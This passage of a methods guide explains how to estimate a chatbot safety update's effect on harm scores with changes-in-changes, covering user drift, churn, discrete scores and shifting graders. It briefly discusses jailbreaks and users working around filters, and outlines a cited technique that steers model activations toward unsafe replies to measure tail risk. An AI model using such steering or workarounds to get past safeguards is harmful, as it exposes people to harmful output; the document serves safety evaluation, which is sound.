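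Suppose that every level of latent risk u becomes g(u) after the update date, where g is increasing and the same in both groups. The untreated score is then h(g(u), 1), which we can write as h\*(u, 1). This new function increases with u because both g and h do, and it is the same in both groups. The original assumptions therefore hold with the old mix of latent risk and with h\* in place of h. In effect, the method includes the change in users in the change in the score that each level of risk produces.

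In the example used to build the counterfactual distribution, the comparison group's scores went from 0–40 to 0–60. A new jailbreak might have multiplied the scores by 1.5, or riskier requests might have multiplied them by 1.2 and a jailbreak by another 1.25, which gives the same total. The treated group's counterfactual range is 0 to 30 in both cases, so the analyst doesn't need to know which happened. The average change can differ between the groups, as it does here, because only the function that maps old scores to new ones has to be the same.

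### A change in one group only

Now suppose the comparison group's scores stay between 0 and 40, the update has no effect, and the treated group's users start asking for worse things, which moves the treated group's scores from 0–20 to 5–25. The map leaves every score unchanged, so the counterfactual range is 0 to 20, and the update appears to have raised harm by 5 points at every quantile. If the update had lowered every score by 5 points, the estimate would have been zero.

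A change in the comparison group alone causes the opposite error. If its scores had moved from 0–40 to 5–45 while the treated group's stayed at 0–20, the method would have predicted 5–25 for the treated group, and an update with no effect would have appeared to lower every score by 5 points. Developers are less likely to question this error because it makes the update look successful.

In either case, the analyst can't detect the problem from the score distributions alone, because a real effect of the same size would produce the same data. Timing can help, since changes in the user base are often gradual and may begin before the update, while the update's direct effect on replies begins on the day of release. The analyst can also run a harm classifier on the first prompt of each conversation, which the model has not yet influenced within that conversation. If first prompts became more harmful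 only in the treated group, and did so before the release, the update did not cause that part of the rise.

Two further groups can sometimes correct the error. Akbari and Kiyavash's "triple changes" method uses a second region in which nobody received the treatment. Suppose a developer updates only free accounts outside the EU, and that scores would have changed as follows without the update:

| | Before | After |
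|---|---|---|
| Free accounts outside the EU (treated) | 0 to 20 | 8 to 28 |
| Paid accounts outside the EU | 0 to 40 | 3 to 43 |
| Free accounts in the EU | 0 to 30 | 5 to 35 |
| Paid accounts in the EU | 0 to 40 | 0 to 40 |

Ordinary changes-in-changes predicts a range of 3 to 23 for the treated group when the comparison group is paid accounts outside the EU, and 5 to 25 when it is free accounts in the EU. Both predictions are too low because free accounts and accounts outside the EU each had their own increase. In the EU, scores rose 5 points more for free accounts than for paid accounts. The triple method adds this difference to the 3-point rise among paid accounts outside the EU, which gives the correct range of 8 to 28.

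The method assumes that the drift between free and paid accounts is the same function in both regions. It also builds the counterfactual from seven samples instead of three, so the estimate is noisier. It seems most useful when a developer releases an update to one plan in one region, because the developer's logs then already include the other three groups.

### A hidden type of conversation that grows in both groups

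A change can look common to both groups and still cause an error. Suppose that ordinary conversations score from 0 to 20 and high-risk ones from 60 to 100, but that the analyst has no label to tell them apart in advance. The update does nothing, and the high-risk type grows by 10 percentage points in both groups:

| Share of high-risk conversations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 40% | 50% |
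| Comparison group | 10% | 20% |

The method predicts the treated group's share of severe outputs, those scoring 60 or more, in four steps:

1. After the update date, 80% of comparison scores lie between 0 and 20, and the other 20% are severe.
2. Before the date, 90% of comparison scores spread evenly from 0 to 20, so the 80th percentile was 20 × 80/90 = 17.8. The map therefore turns every earlier score above 17.8 into a severe one.
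3. In the treated group, 40% of earlier scores were severe already. Another 60% × (20 − 17.8)/20 = 6.7% lay between 17.8 and 20.
4. The predicted share of severe outputs is 40% + 6.7% = 46.7%. The observed share is 50%, so the method reports a false rise of 3.3 percentage points.

The error arises because the same growth in percentage points replaces a different share of ordinary conversations in each group. In the comparison group, high-risk conversations replaced 10 of every 90 ordinary ones, or one in nine. The method applies this rate to the treated group, where the true rate was 10 in 60, or one in six.

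Higher on the scale, the error is larger and has the opposite sign. Because there are new severe scores, the map moves every score that was already severe into the range from 80 to 100. The method therefore predicts that 40% of treated scores will be 80 or more, but the true share is 25%. The same useless update appears to raise the share of outputs above 60 but cut the share at 80 or more by 15 points.

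Difference-in-differences would get both the severe share and the mean right here, because the high-risk type's share grew by the same number of percentage points in each group. If one in nine ordinary conversations had become high-risk in both groups, changes-in-changes would have gotten the share above 60 right and difference-in-differences would have gotten it wrong. Neither pattern of growth in a hidden type is obviously more natural.

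This kind of change is visible in the comparison group's map, which rises smoothly to a score of 20 and then jumps to 60. A jump suggests that one type of conversation has replaced another, rather than that every conversation became somewhat worse. The analyst can read a sample of the severe conversations from both periods and look for what they have in common. If a classifier can recognise the type from the first prompt, matching on the type removes the error.

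### How much hidden drift a result can withstand

An analyst who cannot rule out hidden changes can ask how large they would have to be to overturn the result. Akbari and Kiyavash provide bounds for this. Let δ be the largest change allowed, at any level of latent risk, in the share of a group's conversations at or below that level. In the last example, δ is 10 percentage points. The counterfactual distribution C(y) then satisfies

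F₁₀(F₀₀⁻¹(F₀₁(y) − δ)) − δ ≤ C(y) ≤ F₁₀(F₀₀⁻¹(F₀₁(y) + δ)) + δ.

The δ inside the brackets allows for drift in the comparison group, and the δ outside allows for drift in the treated group.

In the example where the comparison group went from 0–40 to 0–60 and the treated group started at 0–20, C(y) was y/30, so the bounds are y/30 ± 3δ except near the ends of the range. Drift in the comparison group counts twice because that group's earlier scores spread over a range twice as wide as the treated group's. If δ is 1 percentage point, the counterfactual median is between 14.1 and 15.9 rather than exactly 15. The observed median was 12, so the effect is between −2.1 and −3.9. We can still conclude that the update lowered the median if δ is below 3.3 percentage points.

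The bounds are much wider in the hidden-type example. With a δ of 10 points, the counterfactual share of severe outputs could be anywhere from 30% to 63.3%. The observed share was 50%, so the update could have lowered it by up to 13.3 points or raised it by up to 20. The bounds include the true effect, zero, but are too wide to show whether the update helped or hurt.

Estimates of rare harms are even more sensitive to changes in the prompts. If δ exceeds 1 percentage point, the upper bound on the counterfactual 99th percentile is always the top of the scale, because the new high-risk conversations could make up all of the worst 1%.

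Akbari and Kiyavash also allow for imperfect ordering. If at most a share ε/2 of a group's conversations have scores in the wrong order relative to any given level of risk, the bounds hold with δ + ε in place of δ.

### How fast chatbot use changes

Nobody appears to have published direct estimates of how fast latent risk changes in chatbot traffic, but several studies measure how fast the user base and what people use chatbots for change. This gives some idea of what δ might be.

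Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, examined conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, and compared them with the public WildChat logs from March 2023 to August 2024. A model labelled the purpose of each conversation. The shares below are for the start and end of each period:

| Purpose | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a simple fact | 62.4% → 49.2% | 32.2% → 16.6% |
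| Gathering information on a complex question | 12.7% → 19.2% | 22.7% → 11.3% |
| Generating text | 6.1% → 11.6% | 22.8% → 55.3% |

On Copilot, the share of simple look-ups fell by about 2 percentage points a month. If an analyst compares the two weeks before an update with the two weeks after it, the midpoints of the periods are two weeks apart, so drift at this rate would lower the share by about 1 point. With three months on each side, it would lower the share by more than 6 points. The Copilot sample excludes everyone who used the service in the first three months of 2024, so it consists mostly of new users, and an established user base may change more slowly.

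Information gathering became more common on Copilot and less common in WildChat. The two periods only partly overlap, but the difference is a reason not to assume that users of two chatbots will change in the same way.

Hicke and Tomlinson also followed about 12,000 Copilot users individually. These users' habits changed little, and most of the overall change came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. A developer could therefore reduce drift by restricting both groups to accounts opened well before the update, though the estimate would then exclude new users.

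OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of tasks is cumulative, so it can rise even if users' habits are stable. The increase in messages matters more for changes-in-changes. If some established users write much more than before while others don't, the mix of conversations changes even when each user keeps making the same kinds of request. Giving each account the same weight in both periods would limit this problem.

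Prompts to a consumer chatbot and a workplace assistant may change in different ways over time, which is a further reason to be careful about using business customers as a comparison group. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), the share of work-related messages on consumer ChatGPT declined steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. Microsoft's M365 Copilot is used almost entirely for work, and *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which covers about 5.5 million Copilot sessions, found a shift from search-like questions towards writing and communication.

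Usage also changes differently from country to country. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from four countries, reports that the split between work and other uses had been stable since mid-2024 in India, Nigeria and Pakistan. In Brazil, the split was almost even in early 2023 and later moved to about 80% non-work. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from users over 35 rose by more than 10 percentage points within a year in France and Czechia, about twice the average increase across countries. Someone comparing regions over several months could easily mistake such changes for an effect of the update.

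Automated traffic can change much faster than human habits. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that one broad topic grew from 34% of its WildChat conversations in January 2025 to 60% in June. Hicke and Tomlinson found that large numbers of prompts with identical templates, for tasks such as translation, caused sudden spikes in the later WildChat logs, and they dropped everything after August 2024 from their main analysis. The Australian increase may have a similar cause. An analyst can spot such traffic from jumps in daily volume and repeated wording, and should remove it before estimating anything.

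An analyst can check whether the study period was unusual using OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers topics, regions and age groups on consumer ChatGPT from July 2024 to September 2026. A period in which all of these changed quickly is a poor choice for a before-and-after study. The check is imperfect because topics and latent risk can each change without the other.

### Users who adapt to the update

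People may also change their prompts because of the update. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word, users either escalate or stop interacting. Users can notice a change even if it isn't announced. In *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romantic relationships with chatbots, one user asks, "Was the filter reinforced this month?"

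Prompt changes that users make in response to the update do not bias the counterfactual distribution, because they would not have happened without the update. They are part of its effect, along with the changes in the model's replies. If a filter lowers scores by 5 points and users then find phrasings that raise them by 2, the method estimates a net effect of −3 points on live conversations.

However, the estimate may change as users learn to get around the update. If they need a month to find a workaround, the first week's results will look better than the lasting effect. An analyst can estimate the effect separately for each week after the release, but hidden drift also accumulates over those weeks. A fading benefit might therefore mean that users adapted, or that the treated group's requests became riskier for other reasons.

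Workarounds can also reach the comparison group. Suppose people write a jailbreak to get past the updated model and post it online, and it also works on the old model. If it raises the comparison group's range from 0–40 to 0–44, the treated group's predicted range without the update becomes 0–22 when it should be 0–20. The estimate then overstates how much harm the update prevented, because the prediction includes harm from a jailbreak that people wrote in response to the update. The analyst can search for the same jailbreak text in both groups and check where it appeared first.

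An experiment can measure adaptation directly. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) describes one in which 2,059 people used different versions of an image generator to reproduce a target picture, writing at least ten prompts each. Because everyone had the same kind of task, the researchers could study how both prompts and outputs changed with the model. A safety researcher could do the same with harmless requests that a filter tends to refuse, and count how many rephrasings people try under each version.

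### Users who leave for another service

Some users will leave instead of adapting. For companion chatbots, possible causes include tighter limits on what users may say or role-play, changes to the underlying model, and Character.AI's ban on users under 18 (*Disrupted Companionship*, 2026). Evidence from social media suggests that departures can be substantial. Cima and colleagues found that about 15% of affected users left Reddit permanently after its "Great Ban" in 2020 (cited in *Reddit Rehab*, 2025).

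Suppose the treated group's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 20, and the riskiest tenth of its users leave because they dislike a new filter. Replies to everyone else stay the same. The remaining scores run from 0 to 18, so the median falls from 10 to 9 and the 90th percentile from 18 to 16.2. The method correctly estimates that harm on the service fell by a tenth at every percentile, but no conversation became safer. The people who left may be having the same conversations elsewhere. If they left for an unrelated reason, such as a competitor's lower price, the filter caused none of this drop.

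The error grows if the users who leave the treated service move to the comparison service. Suppose the comparison service has as many conversations as the treated one, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 40. The newcomers add 10% to its traffic, and their conversations all score between 18 and 20. This raises the comparison group's 25th percentile from 10 to 11, so the method predicts a counterfactual median of 11 for the treated group. The estimated effect on the median is then −2, twice the true change on the treated service.

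A fall in the number of active accounts is the obvious sign that users have moved to another service, especially if the fall is largest among accounts with high scores before the update. But people may also use both services. *Reddit Rehab* reviews research finding that some users who moved from Twitter to Mastodon kept both accounts for a while and eventually returned. A chatbot user could keep using the updated service for homework and take harmful requests to another, so the account would stay active while its first prompts became milder.

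Users who move between one company's products can also end up in both groups. When the companion service SpicyChat lost its iPhone app, affected users had to move to the web version, so an analyst comparing the app with the website would have found the same people in both groups. Assigning each account to a group based on which version it used before the update avoids this.

A share or quantile can also rise because harmless users leave. If 10 of 1,000 conversations are severe and an over-cautious update causes users who had 100 of the harmless ones to leave, the severe share rises from 1% to 1.1%, though the number of severe conversations is unchanged. The analyst should therefore report the number of severe conversations per 1,000 accounts that existed before the update, as well as the distribution of scores.

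### New misuse outside the comparison group's range

Changes-in-changes can never predict a score higher than the comparison group's highest later score. This is a problem when a new kind of misuse appears only in the treated group. Suppose comparison scores stay between 0 and 40, and treated scores stay between 0 and 20 except for a new kind of request, which makes up 2% of conversations and scores 80 to 90. The method predicts a 99th percentile of 19.8, but the observed one is 85, so an update unrelated to the new misuse appears to have raised the 99th percentile by about 65 points.

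New features are a likely source of such requests. OpenAI reports that multimedia use rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after it released a new image tool in April 2026. If a developer releases an image tool only to paying users in the same month as a safety update, misuse of the tool has no counterpart among free users. The analyst can exclude conversations that use the tool and say that the estimate does not cover them.

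Treated scores above the comparison group's later range are a warning, but the update may have caused them rather than background changes. To find out, the analyst has to read the conversations and ask whether the old model could have received the same requests.

New misuse does not break the method if it affects only comparison scores higher than any in the treated group. For example, if a jailbreak raises only comparison scores that were already above 20, and no treated score was above 20, the part of the map that the method uses does not change.

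### Updates that change which prompts are risky

An update might make a model much stricter about extremism and accidentally more permissive about dieting. Suppose that requests for crash diets and requests for extremist propaganda each make up half of the conversations, and that before the update the diet requests scored from 0 to 10 and the propaganda requests from 10 to 20. The update then swaps the ranges, so the diet requests score from 10 to 20 and the propaganda requests from 0 to 10. This swap does not bias the estimate of the counterfactual distribution, because the method assumes nothing about scores with the update.

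The treated group's scores run from 0 to 20 both before and after the update, so the estimated effect is zero at every rank. The swap would show up only in separate estimates for each topic, as +10 for diets and −10 for propaganda.

Such a reordering breaks some other methods. Kook and Pfister (2024), in *Instrumental Variable Estimation of Distributional Causal Effects*, study methods that rely on an instrument, something that affects the outcome only by influencing who gets a treatment. One version of their method requires "rank similarity", which means that among people with the same hidden characteristics, ranks have the same distribution with and without the treatment. Chance may change an individual's rank, but an update that systematically moves one type of request above another violates the condition.

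The reordering does become a problem for changes-in-changes at the next update. Suppose the developer gives the treated group a second update in November and uses the same comparison group, which is still on the original model. The treated group's scores before November come from the model with the first update, so a score of 15 now indicates a diet request in the treated group and a propaganda request in the comparison group. If an election then makes propaganda requests riskier, the map will apply that change to the treated group's diet requests. The comparison group for the second update should consist of users who received the first one.

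### When users change over time but are alike in both groups

The standard model allows the two groups to have different users but requires each group's mix of users to stay the same over time. Some comparisons have the opposite structure. Athey and Imbens give the example of two hospitals that receive patients at random and use different technologies. Patients' health changes from year to year but is the same at both hospitals within any year. Then one hospital adopts a new technology.

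A chat company that sends each conversation at random to one of two developers' models would be in the same position. Its users may change every month, but both models receive the same mix. If one developer updates its model, the analyst can't measure the update's effect by comparing the two models only afterwards, because they may already have differed.

The reversed changes-in-changes model covers this case. The untreated score is Y = h(U, G), where G is the group, so the same risk can produce different scores in the two groups but must produce the same score in both periods. The mix of latent risk may change over time but must be the same in both groups within each period. The counterfactual distribution is

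C(y) = F₀₁(F₀₀⁻¹(F₁₀(y))).

To estimate what the treated scores would have been without the update, the analyst maps each comparison score from before the update to the treated score at the same rank, then applies that mapping to the later comparison scores.

Suppose the comparison group's scores move from 0–40 to 20–60, and the treated group's scores before the update ran from 0 to 20:

- In the standard model, background changes added 20 points to every score, so the treated group's counterfactual range is 20 to 40.
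- In the reversed model, the treated group's model gives half the score that the comparison group's does for the same risk. Halving the later comparison scores gives a range of 10 to 30.

The reversed estimate comes from the data only up to 20. No comparison score exceeded 40 before the update, so above 20 the estimate assumes that the halving continues at higher scores.

The choice between the standard and reversed models can change the sign of the estimated effect. If the treated group's observed scores run from 15 to 35, the estimated effect of the update is a 5-point drop in every score under the standard model and a 5-point rise under the reversed model. Difference-in-differences gives a mean effect of −5 whichever way the analyst applies it, but only because it assumes that group and time effects are additive.

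The analyst can compare the prompts without using the scores, and this can help show which model is right. The four score distributions can't settle the question, because both models can fit any continuous scores. The reversed model is more plausible if first prompts are alike in both groups each month but change from month to month. The standard model is more plausible if each group's prompts stay the same over time but the groups differ. Ordinary chatbot traffic is likely to have both kinds of difference, so the analyst should match on as many of these differences as possible and report both estimates.

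The choice of formula doesn't matter when the two groups had the same distribution of scores before the update, because both formulas then reduce to the comparison group's later distribution. This is another reason to prefer a comparison group that resembles the treated group from the start, even if a less similar one has more data.

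## Harm scores that are rare, yes-or-no or produced by a changing grader

Real harm data usually contain ties between conversations, unlike the continuous scores in most of the examples so far. Many developers record only whether a classifier flagged a reply. Others use a short scale, such as Sharma and colleagues' four levels. Even a classifier that returns a decimal may give most conversations a zero.

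Ties are a problem because changes-in-changes relies on ranks. If 96% of conversations score zero, a request for a recipe can get the same score as a conversation that came close to harm. If some of those near misses become harmful the next month for reasons unrelated to the update, the analyst can see how many did so in the comparison group, but not how many to expect in the treated group.

A yes-or-no flag doesn't fit the continuous model. That model requires the score to increase strictly with latent risk, so two possible scores allow only two levels of risk. The model also assumes that each group's mix of risk is stable, so a group's harm rate could never change without an update. Athey and Imbens therefore propose a discrete model, in which higher risk never lowers the score but many levels of risk can share one score.

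### The yes-or-no case

Suppose a classifier flags these shares of conversations as harmful:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 6% | 2% |
| Comparison group | 4% | 2% |

In the discrete model, a conversation is harmful if its latent risk exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off can move between periods, but without the update it is the same in both groups. In the comparison group, 4% of conversations exceeded the earlier cut-off and 2% exceeded the later one, so the cut-off rose. In the treated group, 6% exceeded the earlier cut-off, but the flags don't show how many of those would also have exceeded the later one.

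Athey and Imbens get a single estimate by adding an independence assumption: among conversations with the same untreated score in the same period, latent risk has the same distribution in both groups. Under this assumption, the treated group's harmful conversations are as severe overall as the comparison group's. In the comparison group, half of the risk levels that counted as harmful, weighted by how common they were, still counted as harmful later. Applying that proportion to the treated group's earlier harm rate gives a counterfactual rate of 3%. The observed rate was 2%, so the estimated effect is −1 percentage point. Difference-in-differences would give a counterfactual rate of 4% and an effect of −2 points.

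Write p₀₀ and p₀₁ for the comparison group's harm rates before and after, and p₁₀ for the treated group's earlier rate. If the comparison group's rate fell, the counterfactual rate is

p₁₀ × p₀₁ / p₀₀.

If it rose, the counterfactual rate is

1 − (1 − p₁₀) × (1 − p₀₁) / (1 − p₀₀).

Both formulas always give a rate between 0 and 100%, but difference-in-differences can give one outside that range. If the treated group had started at 1%, difference-in-differences would have predicted −1%, while the discrete model would have predicted 0.5%.

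The second formula scales the treated group's share of *harmless* conversations by the comparison group's proportional change in that share. If the comparison group's harm rate had risen from 2% to 4%, the treated group's would have gone from 6% to 7.9%. For rare harms, the model therefore assumes that a fall is proportional in both groups but that a rise is nearly the same number of points. This is hard to justify for a chatbot. A group with three times the rate of harmful conversations probably has more near misses too, so its rate would rise by more than 1.9 points.

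The assumption also fails when the two groups have different kinds of harmful conversations. If most of these are detailed questions about weapons in the treated group and crude jokes in the comparison group, raising the cut-off slightly will reclassify many of the jokes as not harmful, but few of the weapons questions.

### Bounds without the independence assumption

Without that assumption, the analyst can only bound the answer. At the extremes, the treated group's harmful conversations were all so little above the earlier cut-off that none would have exceeded the later one, or all far enough above it that every one would have. The counterfactual rate therefore lies between 0 and 6%, and the effect between −4 and +2 points.

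Athey and Imbens show that such bounds settle the sign of the effect only when the two groups move in opposite directions. Yes-or-no data can therefore prove that an update reduced harm only if harm rose in the comparison group. When harm falls in the comparison group, the treated group's rate might have fallen even to zero without the update, so a fall in the observed rate doesn't prove that the update helped. If the comparison group's rate had instead risen from 2% to 4%, the treated group's rate would have been at least 6% without the update, and the observed 2% would mean that the update lowered harm by at least 4 percentage points.

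The bounds also change abruptly. If the comparison group's rate had stayed at exactly 4%, the counterfactual would have been exactly 6%, but if the rate falls by even 0.01 percentage points, the counterfactual could be anywhere from 0 to 6%. Gutknecht and Liu (2024), in *Changes-in-Changes for Ordered Choice Models with Underreporting*, exclude such exact matches from their theory of estimation because estimates of the bounds are unreliable there even in large samples. An analyst should not assume that a comparison rate is exactly flat because it looks flat.

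### Finer scores and randomly assigned graders

A score with more levels gives narrower bounds. Suppose the same conversations have scores from 0 to 3, and a score of 1 or more counts as harmful:

| Score | Comparison group before | Treated group before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 94% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 2.5% |

After the update date, 2% of comparison conversations were harmful. Before it, 1.5% had scored 3 and 2.5% had scored at least 2, so the new cut-off for harm lies somewhere within the old range for a score of 2. In the treated group, 2.5% had scored 3 and 4% had scored at least 2 before the update, so the counterfactual harm rate is between 2.5% and 4%. The effect is between −2 and −0.5 points, so its sign is clear even though harm fell in both groups. With the independence assumption, the estimate is −1.25 points.

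For any discrete score, the bounds on the counterfactual distribution are

F₁₀(F₀₀⁽⁻¹⁾(F₀₁(y))) ≤ C(y) ≤ F₁₀(F₀₀⁻¹(F₀₁(y))).

The two inverses round in opposite directions. For a share q, F₀₀⁻¹(q) is the lowest score with at least a share q of the earlier comparison conversations at or below it. F₀₀⁽⁻¹⁾(q) is the highest score with at most a share q of them at or below it. The two are usually closer when the score has more levels.

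Covariates can have the same effect. Athey and Imbens show that a covariate narrows the bounds if it moves the cut-off but is unrelated to latent risk within each group. Topic and language probably fail this condition, since some topics attract riskier users. A randomly assigned grader would satisfy it. Suppose a developer randomly sends half of each sample to a lenient grader and half to a strict one that flags only clear cases. The lenient grader counts borderline replies as harmful and produces the comparison group's flags in the yes-or-no example. Before the update, the strict grader flagged 2% of comparison conversations and 3.4% of treated ones. Afterwards, the lenient grader also flagged 2% of comparison conversations, so its new cut-off equals the strict grader's old one. Without the update, the lenient grader would therefore have flagged exactly 3.4% of treated conversations, and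 this result needs no independence assumption. It does require the two graders to rank conversations in the same order, which an analyst can check by giving both of them the same sample.

### Scores that are mostly zero

Some classifiers give a zero to most conversations and a continuous score to the rest. Suppose the scores are as follows:

| | Score of zero | Positive scores |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group before | 96% | 4%, spread evenly from 0 to 80 |
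| Comparison group after | 98% | 2%, spread evenly from 0 to 40 |
| Treated group before | 94% | 2% between 0 and 40, and 4% spread evenly from 40 to 80 |

The quantile-quantile map turns scores up to 40 into zero and subtracts 40 from higher ones. The treated group's counterfactual distribution is therefore 96% zeros, with the other 4% spread evenly from 0 to 40. The comparison group's harm rates are the same as in the yes-or-no example, but the positive scores show how many of the treated group's harmful conversations were severe enough to remain harmful. This gives a counterfactual harm rate of 4%, compared with 3% under the independence assumption.

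If 98% of the treated group's observed scores are zero, every quantile effect up to the 96th percentile is zero, because the observed and counterfactual distributions are both zero there. A zero effect at the median or the 95th percentile is therefore not evidence that the update failed. The analyst should report the effect on the share of positive scores and on percentiles above the 96th. At the 99th percentile, for instance, the counterfactual score is 30.

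The calculation is less complete when harm is rising. If we swap the comparison group's two periods, some comparison conversations that would have scored zero now score up to 40. The data don't show how many such near misses the treated group had, so the method can't determine how common harm would have been. If 6% of the treated group's earlier scores were spread evenly from 0 to 40, its counterfactual score at any rank below the 94th percentile could be anywhere from 0 to 40. Scores above that rank are still determined exactly, because the map adds 40 to every positive score. The 97th percentile, for example, goes from 20 to 60.

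*Evaluating the Impact of Regulatory Policies on Social Welfare in Difference-in-Difference Settings* (Ghanem, Kédagni and Mourifié, 2023) derives bounds for any combination of ties and continuous scores. It assumes that the relationship between group membership and untreated rank stays the same over time. It also shows that Athey and Imbens's discrete bounds can exclude the true value when continuous scores cluster at the top or in the middle of the scale.

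Suppose a grader's scores are continuous up to a maximum of 100. The share of comparison conversations at the maximum falls from 10% to 5%, and the treated group's share before the update is 20%. Athey and Imbens's two bounds coincide and imply that no treated conversation would have scored 100 without the update. The correct bounds are 0 and 20%. An analyst who used Athey and Imbens's bounds would attribute every maximum score in the treated group after the update to the update itself.

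Wages similarly pile up at the legal minimum. Ghanem and colleagues compared US states that raised their minimum wage by at least 25 cents between 2010 and 2015 with states that did not. Among states that started below $8, the effect on the average wage was between −$1.49 and +$0.06. For the lowest-paid tenth, the effect on the average wage was between +$0.19 and +$0.41. Bounds can therefore be informative about the part of the distribution that a policy targets even when they are too wide to show whether the overall mean rose or fell.

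### Scores above the comparison group's highest

The method cannot predict a score higher than the comparison group's highest later score, which depends heavily on chance when severe harm is rare. If severe cases occur in 1 in 6,000 conversations, as in Anthropic's figures for severe distorted action, a sample of 10,000 comparison conversations has a 19% chance of containing none. The method would then predict no severe cases in the treated group without the update, so any that occurred there would appear to come from the update.

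An analyst can collect a larger comparison sample or merge the top levels of the scale, though merging them means no longer measuring the most severe harm separately. A third option, from extreme value theory, is to fit a curve to the highest observed scores and extend it. *Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects* (2026) describes recent methods of this kind for data such as financial losses and environmental hazards. Many of them assume a power law. For example, if 1% of losses exceed $10,000 and 0.1% exceed $100,000, a power law predicts that 0.01% exceed $1 million. A harm score with a maximum of 1 or 100 can't follow a power law all the way to that maximum. Counts, such as the number of harmful replies an account receives in a month, seem a better fit. The analyst would also have to adapt these methods to changes-in-changes, and the result would depend on the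 assumed curve in the range where there are no data to check it.

### Replacing a flag with a probability

A yes-or-no flag records whether one of the chatbot's possible replies was harmful, so a prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful reply and one with a 1 in 5 chance will usually both count as harmless. Estimating each prompt's probability of a harmful reply gives a continuous score with few ties. The average of these probabilities is the expected harm rate, so the mean effect is still the change in that rate. The quantile effects describe how the distribution of risk across prompts changes.

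In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured these probabilities by repeated sampling. Five small open-weight models each generated 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. A grader model scored every reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most predictable reply, but 74% harmfully at least once in 10,000 replies. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

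Ten thousand replies per prompt would be too expensive for most logs. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which draws replies from a less safe model and corrects for the difference:

1. They find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates unsafe from safe examples, and push the activations along it during generation. The altered model complies more often.
2. They keep the altered model close to the original, by blending the two models' predictions or by switching back to the original after the first few words. They choose the settings on a tenth of the requests.
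3. They draw k replies from the altered model and grade them. Each harmful reply gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

The estimated probability of harm for a prompt is

(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ),

where p and q are the probabilities of reply xᵢ under the original and altered models, and h is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times likelier under the altered model therefore counts as a thousandth of a reply. These estimates matched the brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

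To use such scores in changes-in-changes, an analyst would estimate each logged prompt's probability of harm under the model its user had at the time. With 10,000 prompts in each of the four samples and 500 replies per prompt, the analyst would have to generate and grade 20 million replies. Taking fewer replies would bring back the ties, because with 100 replies sampled in the ordinary way, a prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm gets an estimate of zero 99% of the time.

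The probabilities are also very sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest paraphrase. Prompts with the same meaning can therefore have very different latent risks, which limits how much matching on topic can help.

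The technique requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can apply it only to open models. Angell and colleagues tested it on single questions to models that do not reason before answering. Estimating harm over several turns would require a simulated user.

The grader's errors matter more here than usual because, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out, false positives accumulate when many candidate replies are generated. If a grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, 63% of safe prompts will get at least one flag in 10,000 samples. Some of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B could be false positives. A probability far below the grader's false-positive rate means little.

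### A grader that changes for everyone

The grader may change between the two periods. Changes-in-changes still works if the new version rescales every score by the same strictly increasing function in both groups, because the quantile-quantile map includes this rescaling along with the other background changes. The estimated effect is in the new grader's units, so its size is not comparable with estimates from the old grader.

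Yes-or-no flags are less protected against changes in the grader. If a more lenient grader raises the cut-off for harm, the analyst again needs the independence assumption or has to accept wide bounds. A more lenient grader alone could have caused the comparison group's fall from 4% to 2%.

The best-known case of a changing grader is the Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) rescored a public set of about 100,000 prompts that the service had first scored by September 2020. By February 2023, the number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen by almost half, from 21,744 to 11,676. The service's operators had retrained it, apparently without always telling users. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, but 232 went the other way. An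 increasing transformation of the old scores could have moved prompts across the toxicity threshold in only one direction, so the new version had also changed how some prompts ranked against each other.

The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a widely used benchmark, had scored 37 language models at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs together, 24 of the models changed rank on the share of toxic outputs, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

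Language models have since taken over much of this grading, and their scores can shift more between versions. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini as reviewers of scientific papers. The share of papers they accepted fell by 52 and 53 percentage points. In six further comparisons of the same versions, it fell by 43 to 79 points, and no paper moved from rejection to acceptance. This is consistent with a grader that became stricter but still ranks the papers in the same order.

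Other updates clearly do not preserve it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), Mistral-Small rated a fixed set of proposals, and switching from version 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. The new version also gave 93% of the proposals the same score. If a harm grader changed in this way, the analyst's scores would be almost all tied.

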